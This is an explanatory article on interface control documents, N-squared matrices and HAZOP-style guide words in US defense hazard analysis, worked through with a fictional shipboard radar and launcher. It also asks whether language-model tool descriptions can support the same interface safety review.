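# Interface control documents and N-squared diagrams in hazard identification, and whether language-model tool descriptions can do the same job

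## Interfaces, hazards and the documents that describe them

An interface control document (ICD) is a written agreement about what passes between two parts of an engineered system, such as data, commands, electrical power or mechanical force. Defense and space programs use ICDs so that separate companies can build parts that work together. Safety engineers also read them to look for accidents that no part could cause alone. Software developers now connect language models to other programs by writing a short description of each program for the model to process. These descriptions also cover what passes between the two sides, but they are written to help the model call the program correctly. Whether they contain enough information for a safety review is an open question.

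### A radar and a fire-control computer

A ship might have a radar, a fire-control computer and a gun. The radar follows an aircraft and sends the computer a track several times a second. Each track gives the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and the time they were measured. The computer uses the track to predict where the aircraft will be when a shell arrives, and points the gun there.

Together the three form a system, a set of elements that produces a result none of them could produce alone. The radar and the computer are subsystems, which have components of their own and often come from different manufacturers. If the radar sat on another ship that had its own work to do, the whole would be a system of systems, a set of separately built systems that together do what none can do alone. Redmond (2007) distinguishes the two by autonomy in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis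 Technique*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each member of a system of systems can do something useful by itself, which a subsystem usually cannot.

An interface is a boundary across which two parts of a system exchange data, commands, power or force. A flow is one named item that crosses an interface in one direction. For example, track data flows from a radar to a computer, and a request to search a sector of the sky flows back. NASA's *Training Manual for Elements of Interface Definition and Control* (Lalli, Kastner and Hartt, 1997) defines an interface a little differently, as a design feature of one piece of equipment that affects a design feature of another. It treats whatever a program assigns to one source as a "piece of equipment", so the formal interfaces change when the program divides the work differently. If one contractor supplies both the radar and the computer,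 the program's top-level documents may omit the boundary between them, though the track data still crosses it.

A mishap is an event that causes death, injury, damage or loss, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. On the ship, one mishap is a shell hitting a friendly aircraft. One hazard is that the radar's clock has drifted while the gun is free to fire. Redmond stresses that a hazard must include the conditions as well as the danger. This helps engineers, who can correct a clock but can do little with a hazard described only as "wrong target". In US defense work, the definitions have contractual force. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the current edition of MIL-STD-882E, includes its definitions in the minimum requirements for an acceptable safety effort on any defense system.

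An interface hazard is a hazard in which a fault in one part causes a mishap in another through a defined interface. Redmond's wording also covers "a failure or partial performance" that crosses the interface, possibly through a third system, so a late or incomplete track counts as well as a dead radar. This class of hazard is easy to overlook. The drifting clock, for example, does no harm inside the radar and becomes dangerous only at the gun, two subsystems away, and the engineers who understand the clock may know nothing about the gun.

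Redmond expresses the general point in terms of sets:

{mishaps of the joined systems} = union of {mishaps of each system}

{hazards of the joined systems} ≠ union of {hazards of each system}

The argument for the equality is that a mishap needs an uncontrolled release of energy, and connecting a radar to a gun adds no new source of energy. The gun could already hit the wrong aircraft, and the connection adds another way for that to happen. Redmond's own example is a forward observer that sends wrong target data to a destroyer, which then launches a missile at the wrong place. Neither system has this hazard on its own. A safety team that studies the radar and the gun thoroughly but separately can therefore list every mishap and still miss the hazards that come from connecting them.

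Many of the missing hazards run through interfaces, but some do not. Redmond separates out hazards that travel outside any defined interface, such as radar emissions that corrupt signals in nearby equipment, and hazards from a shared resource, such as two systems that together need more bandwidth than the network has. Interface documents help less with these. Lalli and colleagues list electromagnetic interference among the things an ICD can control, but an ICD exists only for parts that someone has already recognized as affecting each other.

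### Three documents for one interface

US programs split the description of an interface across three documents with confusingly similar names. The Department of Defense uses a short standard form, the data item description, to tell contractors what each document must contain.

An interface requirements specification (IRS) lists what an interface must do. The Navy's *Interface Requirements Specification (IRS)* (1999), DI-IPSC-81434A, sets its format and applies when a contract requires the developer to define interface requirements. Each requirement must have its own identifier, a method of checking (such as test or inspection) and wording that permits an objective test. The IRS must also record which side of the interface has fixed characteristics and which is still being developed. If the radar is an existing product and the computer is new, the requirements apply to the computer.

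The next document, the interface design description (IDD), describes the characteristics that designers selected to meet the requirements, according to the Naval Publications and Forms Center's *Interface Design Description (IDD)* (1999), numbered DI-IPSC-81436A. For example, an IRS might require every track to reach the computer within 200 milliseconds, and the IDD would then give the message layout and data link that achieve this. NASA's *Interface Design Description*, a guidance page for the agency's software projects, makes the software development team responsible for writing the IDD. The team should have about 30 percent of it ready at the preliminary design review, before detailed design, and all of it by the critical design review, before building. Both Navy forms are old and change slowly. Library listings show one notice from July 2013 for the *Interface Requirements Specification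 (IRS)* (1999), and entries from 2013 and 2021 for the design description.

The name of the third document, the ICD, has more than one meaning. NPFC's *Interface Control Document (ICD)* (2015, DI-SESS-81248) describes it as a record of all the interface information a project generates. The 2000 edition of the *Interface Control Document (ICD)* form specified a list of the approved information, its revision history, a cross-reference to the parts it applies to, and links to the documents themselves, which is closer to a controlled index than to a technical description. Elsewhere the ICD holds the technical content itself. In a US Department of Justice template, the ICD sets requirements for the interface between two systems, and the ICDs of Lalli and colleagues contain signal characteristics, dimensions and message timing. The second sense is the useful one for a safety reviewer. In that sense,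 an ICD is the agreed, change-controlled description of an interface and is binding on both sides.

### How two sides agree, and how they change their minds

Lalli and colleagues describe the steps for approving an ICD. A custodian, preferably someone with no stake in either side, drafts the document and sends it to every center and contractor involved. They have 30 working days to comment, though each program can adjust this period. The custodian then proposes a resolution for each comment, and if everyone has had proper warning, silence counts as consent. Disputes go to an interface control working group, whose members must have the authority to commit their organizations. The contractors sign first, followed by the project authority, whose signature makes the document the baseline, the only official definition of the interface.

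The manual recommends baselining very early, as soon as the drawings contain 10 percent of the needed information. The ICD should reach 80 percent of its detail by the preliminary design review and 99 percent near the critical design review. (NASA's figure of 30 percent for the design description at the first of these reviews is much lower, probably because two organizations have to settle what they owe each other before either can design its software.)

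Signing an ICD that is nine-tenths empty makes sense only because it also records what is missing. Lalli and colleagues call each gap a void. The entry for a void lists the missing data, who will supply it, who needs it and by what date, and, where possible, bounds within which the other side can safely design in the meantime. Suppose nobody yet knows the delay between the radar's measurement and its message. If the ICD lists that delay as a void, bounded at half a second and due in March, a safety reviewer knows what limit to assume and when to expect the figure, whereas if the ICD omits the delay, the reviewer can't tell whether anyone has thought about it.

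Any group on the project can request a change. The request must describe and justify the change and estimate how rejecting it would affect redesign, testing, cost and schedule. The custodian assesses the technical effect on the system and on the subsystem across the boundary, then issues a notice that shows the old text alongside the new. The notice goes through the same review as the original document. For interfaces that need approval from all sides, NASA's *Interface Management*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, requires that approval to be unanimous.

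*MIL-HDBK-61A*, a 2001 Defense Department handbook, says the parties should have a legal responsibility to each other, because even well-meant technical agreements can collapse when money runs short. Where no contract links two companies, they may need a separate agreement, and the government arbitrates disputes the working group cannot settle. The radar's manufacturer therefore cannot decide alone to halve the rate at which the radar sends tracks, even if the change would improve the radar. The department issued a new edition of the handbook, *Configuration Management Guidance*, in 2020.

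### The fields, and what a safety reviewer does with them

The Navy's form for the IRS describes an interface at four levels. The lowest is the data element, such as the distance to the aircraft. Data elements make up an assembly, here the whole track message. A communication method carries the assembly across the interface, and a protocol sets the rules of the exchange. NASA's guidance for the IDD uses the same levels and most of the same fields. The table applies the main fields to the radar and the computer.

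| Field | Why a safety reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Identifier and names | A unique identifier lets the reviewer follow one flow through every document, and a list of synonyms exposes two teams that use "range" for different quantities. |
| Sources and recipients | Without the list of recipients, nobody can trace how far a bad track spreads. |
| Data type, size and format | A field too short for its value can cut off digits and so move the target, with no component broken. |
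| Units of measurement | If the radar sends yards and the computer reads meters, every target appears about 9 percent too far away. |
| Range or list of possible values | The computer can reject an impossible speed only if someone has stated which speeds are possible. |
| Accuracy and precision | A position good to 500 meters is enough to alert a crew and useless for aiming a gun. |
| Timing, frequency and sequencing | An aircraft at 300 meters per second covers 600 meters in two seconds, so the reviewer needs to know how old a track can be. |
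| Priority | On a busy link, a message that identifies the target as friendly could wait behind routine tracks. |
| Legality checks, error control and recovery | After a corrupted message the computer might keep the last track, drop it or shut down, and each response carries its own hazard. |
| Connection and status reporting | Silence from the radar can mean an empty sky or a dead link. |
| Security | Authentication of the sender determines how easily a forged track could steer the gun. |
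| States and modes | A radar in a training mode may send simulated tracks, which the computer must not treat as real. |
| Criticality | A safety flag shows the reviewer where to look first and warns later designers not to treat the item as routine. |

The Navy's form covers criticality in one paragraph at the end of the requirements, while NASA's guidance attaches a safety entry to each data element, assembly and communication method. NASA's arrangement suits a reviewer better, because a reviewer who sees only a flag on the whole track message cannot tell whether the dangerous item is the position or the time.

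In the Navy's form, the writer has to note where the two sides have different expectations of the same data, such as its size or how often it arrives. If the radar's designers expect to send ten tracks a second and the computer's designers expect to receive two, both subsystems can pass their own tests and still fail when connected.

The form also has limits. Its fields are required only "as applicable", and the writer can refer to other documents instead of filling them in, so an IRS can follow the instructions and still leave out how old a track may be. No field covers the harm a wrong value would do. Lalli and colleagues deliberately narrow the ICD further, to what the two sides need for compatibility, and leave out the internal workings of the equipment. A reviewer may therefore learn from an ICD that a track can arrive two seconds late, but has to go to the computer's own design documents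 to work out the consequences.

A large system has too many interfaces for anyone to remember, so engineers lay them out in an N-squared matrix, a square table with the parts of the system on the diagonal and the flows between them in the other cells. In the ship's matrix, the cell in the radar's row and the computer's column would hold the track data, and the cell in the computer's row and the radar's column would hold the search requests. An empty cell would mean either that two parts exchange nothing or that nobody has noticed an exchange between them.

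### How a language model calls a tool

A language model takes in text and generates more text. To let it look something up or act on the world, a developer connects it to tools, which are ordinary programs the model can call. Many developers do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for making tools available to language models.

Suppose a developer connects a model to the ship's radar so that an officer can ask about tracks in plain English. The developer writes a tool entry, which is everything the model is given about the tool. The entry might consist of a name, "get_track"; a natural-language tool description, "Returns the latest track for an aircraft"; and a schema, which lists the tool's parameters and their types in machine-readable form, here a single track number. The program that runs the model puts this entry into the model's context, the text from which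 the model generates its next output.

The officer asks how fast track 4017 is moving. The model uses the question and the tool entry to generate a call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the argument 4017. The surrounding program, not the model, runs the tool, and may first check the argument against the schema. The result then goes into the context as more text, perhaps "range 21.4, bearing 118, speed 310", and the model generates either an answer or another call.

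This is an interface in the same sense as the one between the radar and the computer, with arguments flowing one way and results the other. For the radar, engineers read the ICD once, before they wrote the fire-control software, and that software has treated the speed field as meters per second ever since. The model has no such code, so on every call it has to infer from the wording of the tool entry and the result whether 310 means knots or meters per second, and whether "latest" means a second ago or an hour ago. If it then passes the number to a second tool, data flows from the radar to a program whose author may never have heard of the radar, and no document describes that flow.

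A tool's developer can write and change its description alone, with no custodian, working group or second signature. That description may be the only written account of the interface that a safety reviewer can get. With an interface control document, the reviewer of the gun system can ask what happens if a track arrives late, in the wrong units or not at all, and can check the answer against a value that both sides signed. Can a tool description support the same questions and checks?

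## What defense standards and handbooks ask for

US defense rules require contractors to look for hazards at interfaces but don't specify which document or diagram to use. The main text is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original issue of MIL-STD-882E. One part of it, which applies to every program whose contract cites the standard, requires a systematic search for hazards covering the system's hardware, software, intended use and interfaces, including those with people.

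The standard also contains 25 optional tasks, which describe specific safety work in more detail. A contractor has to perform a task only if the contract names it. If the contract for the ship's gun system cited the standard but none of its tasks, the contractor would have to consider the link between the radar and the fire-control computer, but would not have to produce a separate analysis of it. The department restored the task descriptions in 2012 at the request of government and industry. Two of the tasks that deal most directly with interfaces, functional hazard analysis and system-of-systems hazard analysis, were new in that issue.

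### The tasks that deal with interfaces

In Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis, the contractor works through 20 possible sources of mishaps while the design is still a proposal. These include "interfaces and controls" and the connection to other systems in a network. For software, the contractor must set design criteria for commands and responses that affect safety, and include those criteria in the software specifications. The task lists examples of what can go wrong, including an unintended command, a missing command, a command or response at the wrong time, and one of the wrong magnitude. On the ship, the computer might turn the gun when no one has asked it to, fail to stop it, stop it too late, or turn it 40 degrees instead of 4.

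Task 203, the system requirements hazard analysis, requires the contractor to ensure that safety requirements are included in the system and software specifications and the interface requirements specifications (IRSs), and to define a way to verify each one. Suppose an analysis finds that the computer has to reject any track more than half a second old. The computer can do this only if each track includes its time of measurement, so the requirement to include that time belongs in the IRS for the link. The IRS is the only type of interface document the standard names, and the standard uses it to record the results of safety work, not as a source for finding hazards.

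Task 205, system hazard analysis, covers the search for hazards that appear when subsystems work together, while Task 204 covers hazards inside each subsystem. Under Task 205, the contractor must consider timing errors, degraded performance, design errors and functions that start when they should not. The contractor must also consider combinations of independent events, dependent events and events that share a cause. The analysis includes products that the program buys off the shelf or receives from the government, such as an existing radar.

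Task 205 also treats a person as a component that receives inputs and produces outputs. If an officer reads a track on a screen and gives permission to fire, the contractor has to examine the interfaces for both the track and the permission. The contractor also has to determine whether a safety measure has created a new hazard. For example, a check that rejects old tracks could leave the gun without a target during an attack.

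In Task 208, functional hazard analysis, the contractor divides the system into subsystems and major components and describes the function of each. The contractor also describes the interfaces between them, including what connects to what and which functional inputs and outputs pass across. For each part and interface, the contractor considers what happens if a function fails, works badly, or occurs at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The list of hazards should include the next effect as well as the final mishap. If a track arrives late, the next effect is a wrong prediction of the aircraft's position, and the final mishap could be a shell hitting a friendly aircraft. A list of parts with their inputs and outputs is very close to the contents of an N-squared matrix, though the task does not call for one.

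The same task determines how closely the program must examine each software function. The contractor combines the severity of the worst consequence with the amount of control the software has. Software that can fire the gun before anything could intervene has the highest level of control, and its failure could kill someone, so it gets a criticality index of 1. The program must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. If someone or something else has to complete each command, and redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition, the index is 2 and the program doesn't have to analyze the code. The amount of work therefore depends partly on which commands cross the interface and who or what can stop them.

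Task 209 applies when the radar and the gun belong to separate systems, such as on two ships. The contractor looks for hazards that exist only because the systems are joined, and must trace each one to a location in the architecture, an interface, the data involved and the organizations with a stake in it. For a stale track, that could mean the data link between the ships, the time field in the message, and the offices responsible for the radar and the gun. The contractor needs a list of the interfaces and their data before doing this tracing.

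An appendix suggests when to use each task. Tasks 205 and 209 do not apply in the earliest program phase, when the government is still comparing solutions. They generally apply during technology and engineering development, and later to design changes. The first interface analyses can therefore begin while an ICD still has many voids, so the bounds recorded for each void are especially useful.

Once the system is in service, the program office has to consider changes to its interfaces and make sure risk managers hear about them, for example by including those managers in configuration control. Task 304 requires the contractor to examine every engineering change proposal and change notice for new hazards. With an ICD, a change to the track message produces such a notice, but a tool description can be edited without one.

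### No required document or matrix

The 2012 text of the Department of Defense standard mentions neither ICDs nor N-squared matrices and leaves the method to the parties. For Tasks 204, 205 and 206 (the last covers operation and maintenance), the government's program manager can specify a technique. If the manager hasn't specified one, or the contractor recommends a different one, the contractor needs the manager's approval before starting. For Tasks 208 and 209, the contract can name a technique, and there is no separate approval step. The contractor has to describe each method, the assumptions and the data. A contractor could comply using an N-squared matrix, a set of ICDs or a plain list of interfaces.

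The form is open, but the analysis needs certain information. A contractor cannot look for timing errors without knowing the timing, and the Task 205 report has to describe the subsystem interfaces. Where a separate team is developing some of the software, the contractor must obtain and use the output of each phase of that team's formal development process. For off-the-shelf products, the contract can specify the technical data the contractor needs.

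The standard therefore would not prevent a contractor from offering a set of tool descriptions as the record of an interface. But the descriptions would have gaps, such as the undefined "latest" in the radar tool's description. The tool's author may also have no formal development process whose output the contractor could request.

### Data that changes meaning between systems

For guidance on analyzing software, MIL-STD-882E refers programs to AOP-52, a NATO publication on munitions-related computing, and to the Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010). The handbook first appeared in 1999, and the 2010 edition predates the standard's 2012 tasks. The handbook's advice on interfaces is much more detailed than the standard's.

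The handbook's premise is that safety is a property of a whole system and can change when the system's context changes. In its example, engineers connect a weapon control system that used to work alone to a command system. The weapon control system then trusts the targets and orders it receives, with no way to check whether they are valid. The engineers designing the connection may not know the older system in detail, and the safety team may have to limit its analysis to the new parts. But the handbook says the analysis must cover the whole combined system, not just the changes.

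Many of the causes it lists involve data that is correct for the sender but wrong for the receiver. Two systems can use different units, data rates, message formats or coordinates. Suppose a ship is heading due east and its radar reports an aircraft 40 degrees to the right of the bow. Measured from north, the aircraft is at 130 degrees. If the computer treats the 40 degrees as measured from north, it points the gun 90 degrees away from the aircraft, although every component has worked as designed. Error protection can also conflict, as when one system requires a checksum (a number that reveals whether a message has changed in transit) and the other cannot accept one.

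Modifying the individual systems often costs too much, so something between them has to translate. It must account for which system sends each item, which system receives it and what form each can handle, and it has to get anything the sender leaves out from another source. These steps take time, so the data is older when it arrives. The Department of Defense handbook treats stale data as a significant cause of hazards. An aircraft's classification can be out of date as well as its position. When someone reclassifies an aircraft from hostile to friendly, the gun may still target it until the new label arrives. Data can also become stale when equipment is shared between tasks, such as when one radar has to search the sky and guide missiles at the same time.

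The handbook warns that many systems already in service have problems exchanging data "although they were designed to the same Interface Requirements Specifications", and that the risk to safety rises with the number of systems joined. The passage gives no figures or named cases, so it counts only as the judgment of experienced engineers. Such a problem could arise if a specification required every track to carry a time without defining whether that is the time of measurement or of transmission. Two teams could each meet the specification and still disagree by a second, and safety reviewers who relied on the specification alone would not find the discrepancy.

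### Checking the code against the document

The Department of Defense handbook, unlike the standard, names the ICD as a basis for safety analysis. During detailed design, the analyst works at the level of the ICD to identify every safety-critical variable that crosses the interface, along with its timing. The analyst then checks that the software enforces each variable's type and examines how it handles errors in the messages. Next, the analyst identifies the failures that could result if the interface stopped working or carried wrong data, links each failure to a hazard of the whole system, and records which organization has a stake in it.

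The handbook shows how precise a data definition may need to be. Software should represent "safe" and "armed" by patterns of at least four bits rather than by 0 and 1, because a single wrong bit would turn 0 into 1. An error in one, two or three bits must not change safe into armed, and neither pattern should be the inverse of the other. (With exactly four bits these two conditions contradict each other, since patterns that differ in all four places are inverses, so a designer needs at least five.) If the software receives any other pattern, it should flag the error and return to a safe state.

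Once there is code, the analyst verifies that it implements the interfaces as the ICD specifies, including what the system does if it loses the connection and whether messages arrive in the right order and on time. According to the handbook, it is usually best to test the whole system and examine the data that actually crosses the interface, under both heavy and light load. Other tests exceed the limits in the interface requirements specification (IRS) or deliver the right data at the wrong time. These tests depend on the documents stating agreed limits. For example, if the IRS sets a maximum track age of half a second, a tester can send a track that is 0.6 seconds old and see whether the computer rejects it.

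According to the handbook, the hardest part is finding how a system contributes to hazards elsewhere when it poses none within its own boundaries. The radar's drifting clock is an example. The handbook's remedy is to have joint working groups agree on which interfaces between their systems could lead to mishaps. If they do not, the problem may come up only in testing, or when an official has to accept the remaining risk.

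### A fault that crosses three contractors

The handbook works through one interface analysis with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. The event is the loss of thrust actuation, the function that controls an engine's thrust. A broken control arm or a pilot shutting down the control unit could cause it, but the handbook follows a third branch, through the software.

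Contractor A builds the thrust actuator and the software that controls it. Contractor B supplies the sensors and the data bus that carries their readings, and Contractor C supplies the computer's operating system. A fault in the operating system stops sensor readings from entering a table that the control software uses, then lets part of the table be overwritten. The control software cannot compensate for the loss of credible readings, so the system enters the hazardous condition.

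Contractor C might find the operating system fault in its own safety analysis, but would struggle to connect it to the engine. Contractor A understands what a loss of thrust means, but can't see inside the operating system. Under the Department of Defense handbook, A therefore starts with the hazard and works down through its causes. When the causes lead outside A's own work, A asks B and C to continue the analysis in their parts of the system.

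This teaching example illustrates the method but cannot show that teams who use the method find more hazards. In the example, an ICD between A and B could specify which readings the control software expects and how often, and a matrix could show the flow from the sensors to the control software. An analyst using either could still miss the operating system, because engineers may regard it as part of the computer rather than a separate part with its own interfaces.

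The handbook warns that software teams often resist adding safety requirements that the analysis produces late in development, and that testers are unlikely to check a requirement that is missing from the specification. It suggests reporting a defect against an existing high-level safety requirement, which teams accept more readily than a new requirement. This works only if someone wrote a suitable requirement early on, which is a good reason to put safety requirements into the IRS from the start.

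### From the standard to the contract

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) explains how to turn the standard and the handbook into contract terms. It recommends that contracts include Tasks 202 to 206 and Task 208, among others, with Task 209 where it applies. It warns that the safety program will probably fall short of the services' requirements if the statement of work omits necessary tasks. When several developers are building critical subsystems, it recommends that the government define the system's mishaps and how its supporting parts contribute to them, because each developer has to account for its own share.

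For functional hazard analysis, the guide sets out four scenarios. A function may be unavailable, may give a degraded, partial or unexpected result, may happen out of sequence, or may happen too early or too late. The analyst has to record the consequence of each scenario separately, because the consequences usually differ. If the radar sends no tracks, the ship may be unable to defend itself. If an old track arrives after a newer one, the computer could aim at a place the aircraft has already left. The function as a whole takes the severity of its worst consequence.

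The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities also have analysts tag requirements that contribute to danger, even if those requirements do nothing to reduce it. Their example is a requirement to "Issue Fire Command". Issuing this command is the system's purpose, so nobody can just remove it, but later engineers can see from the tag that they need other requirements to control it.

Like the standard, the guide leaves the choice of technique open, but any technique must let the analyst see, among other things, the software's functional and physical interfaces with hardware, people and other software, and what could happen if a function is lost, degraded or mistimed. The analyst needs accurate, up-to-date design documents to trace causes. The results must be detailed enough to account for contractual interfaces as well as physical and functional ones. This matters in a case like the thrust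 actuator, where the fault, the data and the consequence belong to different companies.

MIL-STD-882E remains in force with amendments. In GlobalSpec's library listing, *Standard Practice for System Safety*, the newest document history entry is from September 27, 2023, the date of Change 1. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety* lists the amended edition as current. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a local safety supplement from May 2026, still cites revision E. The services are working toward a revision F.

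These texts are evidence of what the government can demand from a contractor. They are much weaker evidence of what contractors do, and they cannot establish that the analyses prevent mishaps. For example, the Department of Defense handbook calls code-level analysis essential for finding where software converts, modifies or uses safety-significant data. This analysis includes checking the code against the ICD. Yet the handbook reports that defense programs outside the nuclear field have historically failed to call for code-level analysis because of the time, cost and resources involved.

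## How an interface matrix becomes a list of hazards

A team can use an N-squared matrix to carry out the hazard search that US defense standards require. The team applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "late" or "reverse", to each flow in the matrix and asks what would happen if the flow went wrong in that way. It then uses the answers to list hazards and write requirements to control them.

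Robert Lano, of the US aerospace company TRW, introduced the matrix in 1977 as the N² chart. The University of Southern California, which hosts the original booklet, credits him with the invention. Engineers first used the chart for data passing between pieces of software. By 1997, some NASA centers were also using it for hardware, Lalli and colleagues report. *Relationships between common graphical representations used in system engineering*, a paper from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), lists it among the five diagrams that systems engineers most often use to describe a system's functions and data.

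### The rules of the matrix

The parts are listed along the diagonal, with each part's outputs in its row and its inputs in its column. Each cell off the diagonal therefore shows what one part sends to another. *N2 Diagram of Systems Engineering Processes*, an appendix to INCOSE's handbook, says to read the chart clockwise. An output from one part to another lower on the diagonal goes right and then down, and the reply goes left and then up.

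An N-squared diagram of a system with N parts has N(N−1) cells off the diagonal, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of cells. Five parts give 20 cells, and 12 parts give 132. In Vitech's *N2 Diagram*, a help page for a commercial systems engineering tool, everything that passes from one function to another goes in the same cell, and the cell is empty if nothing passes. Because one cell can hold several flows, a safety team has to count flows rather than filled cells.

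Suppose the ship from the earlier example carries a missile launcher instead of a gun, and add an operator console and a power unit. The system is fictional, and so are its limits and figures. Its matrix is:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radar** | track data | | | |
| | **Fire-control computer** | launch command | | console status |
| | launcher status | **Launcher** | | |
| power | power | power | **Power unit** | power |
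| | fire command | | | **Operator console** |

The radar sends track data to the computer. The operator sends a fire command from the console to the computer, which then sends a launch command to the launcher. Status messages go from the launcher to the computer and from the computer to the console. The power unit feeds the other four parts. Nine of the 20 cells hold a flow and 11 are blank.

### What the blank cells claim

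A blank cell indicates that nothing passes from one part to another, but this may be wrong. The cell from the computer to the radar is blank because this radar sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern and needs no search requests. If a software update adds search requests and nobody updates the matrix, the team won't ask what happens when a request is late or wrong.

No other part sends the power unit data or commands, so its whole column is blank. But a short circuit in the launcher's motor could pull down the voltage for the radar, computer and console. Both cells between the radar and launcher are also blank, although radio energy from the radar could set off a missile's igniter and missile exhaust could damage the radar's antenna. These effects travel outside any planned interface, so a blank cell can't rule them out.

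An accurate blank can also reveal a danger. Nothing passes directly from the console to the launcher, so the operator can stop a launch only through the computer, which might have started it by mistake. The console also can't switch off the power unit or stop the radar from transmitting while someone works on its antenna. Because neither the radar nor the launcher sends anything to the console, the operator sees only what the computer reports.

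In the INCOSE appendix, a blank is a weaker claim. The appendix maps the typical exchanges between engineering processes and says that a project can add an exchange where a square is empty. That is reasonable for a guide to planning work, but in a hazard analysis someone has to confirm that each blank is correct.

Some versions of the matrix omit direction, which removes many of these claims. Vitech's *Interface N2 Diagram* records only which parts connect, so it fills just the upper half of the table. Lalli and colleagues also use an undirected matrix to sort the interfaces of an orbiting spacecraft into electrical, mechanical and supplied-service types. Without direction, the ship has ten pairs of parts, seven connected and three not. The matrix would no longer show the power unit's empty column. It would also no longer show that the computer has no path to the radar, because the cell for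 that pair would already hold the track data.

### Thirteen guide words

The guide words come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that began in the chemical industry. Redmond gives the basic HAZOP formula as "Guide Word + Parameter = Deviation". For a cooling system, the guide word "none" and the parameter "flow" give the deviation "no flow". For software and system interfaces, Redmond lists 13 guide words and credits them to a 1997 paper by Reese and Leveson.

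| Guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | The intended result does not happen |
| More | There is too much of something |
| Less | There is too little of something |
| As well as | Something unintended comes with the intended result |
| Part of | Some of the content is missing |
| Reverse | The value is the opposite of the intended one |
| Other than | Something different happens instead |
| Omission | An intended output is missing |
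| Commission | An unintended output occurs |
| Early | The output comes too soon |
| Late | The output comes too late |
| Coarse incorrect | The value is wrong |
| Subtle incorrect | The value is wrong in a way that nobody can detect |

Some of these terms overlap, so a team has to agree on what each one means. Here, "none" means a flow stops altogether, while "omission" means one message or a brief period of supply is missing. "Coarse incorrect" means the receiving part could detect that the value is wrong.

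With one flow in each filled cell, the ship has 9 × 13 = 117 prompts. In Redmond's description, a team works through them under a leader, with members from disciplines such as design, test and manufacturing. They collect the drawings, code and other design data, choose the parameters and guide words, and record their answers on worksheets, which a systems engineer then checks. According to Redmond, experience has shown that established lists of guide words are effective at finding hazards, but the thesis gives no figures. A poor choice of guide words can cause a team to miss hazards.

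The worksheets below cover three of the nine flows and use three mishaps: loss of a friendly aircraft, damage to the ship from an attack it failed to stop, and injury to crew near the launcher. The last column gives the interface document field that must contain the information behind each requirement.

### Track data, from the radar to the computer

| Guide word and deviation | Effect | Mishap | Safety requirement | Field |
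|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the radar sends nothing | The console shows an empty sky | Ship damage | The radar sends a status message every second, and the console warns the operator if two are missing | Status reporting |
| More: 400 tracks arrive on a link that can carry 200 | The computer falls behind | Ship damage | The radar sends the nearest approaching aircraft first | Priority |
| Less: a track updates twice a second instead of five times | The computer reacts slowly when the aircraft turns | Ship damage | The radar updates each track at least five times a second | Frequency |
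| As well as: simulated tracks arrive among real ones | The operator fires at an aircraft that does not exist | Loss of friendly aircraft | Every track has a "live" or "simulated" label, and the computer refuses to fire at simulated ones | States and modes |
| Part of: a track has no heading | The computer reuses an old heading | Ship damage | The computer rejects a track if any required element is missing | Legality checks |
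| Reverse: the heading is 180 degrees off | An approaching aircraft seems to be leaving | Ship damage | "Heading" means the direction in which the aircraft is moving, not the one it came from | Names |
| Other than: two aircraft cross and the radar swaps their track numbers | The computer aims at the wrong one | Loss of friendly aircraft | The radar marks both as "uncertain", and the operator identifies them again | List of possible values |
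| Omission: one update is missing | The computer assumes the aircraft has kept going straight | Loss of friendly aircraft | Messages have sequence numbers, and the computer blocks firing after three gaps | Sequencing |
| Commission: a forged track arrives | The operator fires at a false target | Loss of friendly aircraft | The computer accepts tracks only from an authenticated radar | Security |
| Early: tracks arrive while the computer is restarting | The computer loses them | Ship damage | The computer sends a "ready" message, and the radar resends all current tracks | None yet: needs a new flow |
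| Late: a track is more than half a second old | At 300 meters per second, the aircraft has moved more than 150 meters | Loss of friendly aircraft | The computer rejects any track more than half a second old | Timing |
| Coarse incorrect: the altitude is 900 kilometers | The computer points the launcher at nothing | Ship damage | The computer rejects altitudes above 30 kilometers | Range of values |
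| Subtle incorrect: the radar's clock runs slightly ahead | Old tracks look fresher than they are and pass the age check | Loss of friendly aircraft | The radar and computer take the time from one clock | Accuracy, and a new part |

The worksheet shows how one safety measure can depend on another. The half-second limit works only if the radar's clock agrees with the computer's. If a team stopped at "late", its requirement could fail when a clock drifted.

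### The launch command, from the computer to the launcher

| Guide word and deviation | Effect | Mishap | Safety requirement | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the command link fails | The launcher can't fire | Ship damage | A second line connects the computer and launcher | Connection |
| More: the same command arrives twice | The launcher fires a missile that nobody ordered | Loss of friendly aircraft | Each command has its own number, and the launcher acts on each number once | Error control |
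| Less: the command is for one missile instead of two | The single missile misses | Ship damage | The launcher reports the number it received, and the console shows it beside the operator's order | Status reporting |
| As well as: a maintenance test instruction arrives with the command | The hatch moves during the launch | Crew injury | The launcher ignores test instructions in firing mode | States and modes |
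| Part of: the command has no target position | The missile leaves without a target | Loss of friendly aircraft | The launcher rejects incomplete commands | Legality checks |
| Reverse: "hold" arrives as "launch" | The missile leaves after the operator has decided not to fire | Loss of friendly aircraft | The codes for the two differ in at least four bits | Data format |
| Other than: the command names the wrong missile tube | A missile leaves a tube that crew are servicing | Crew injury | The launcher disables any tube with an open service door | States and modes |
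| Omission: one command is lost on a working link | The operator waits for a missile that never leaves | Ship damage | The launcher acknowledges each command within 0.2 seconds | Timing |
| Commission: the computer sends a command without the operator's permission | The launcher fires | Loss of friendly aircraft | The launcher also needs a permission signal directly from the console | None yet: needs a new flow |
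| Early: the command arrives before the hatch opens | The missile hits the hatch | Crew injury | The launcher fires only after a sensor confirms that the hatch is open | Sequencing |
| Late: the command arrives two seconds after the operator's decision | The operator may have learned since then that the aircraft is friendly | Loss of friendly aircraft | Each command expires after one second | Timing |
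| Coarse incorrect: the target is beyond the missile's reach | The missile falls short | Ship damage | The launcher rejects targets beyond a stated distance | Range of values |
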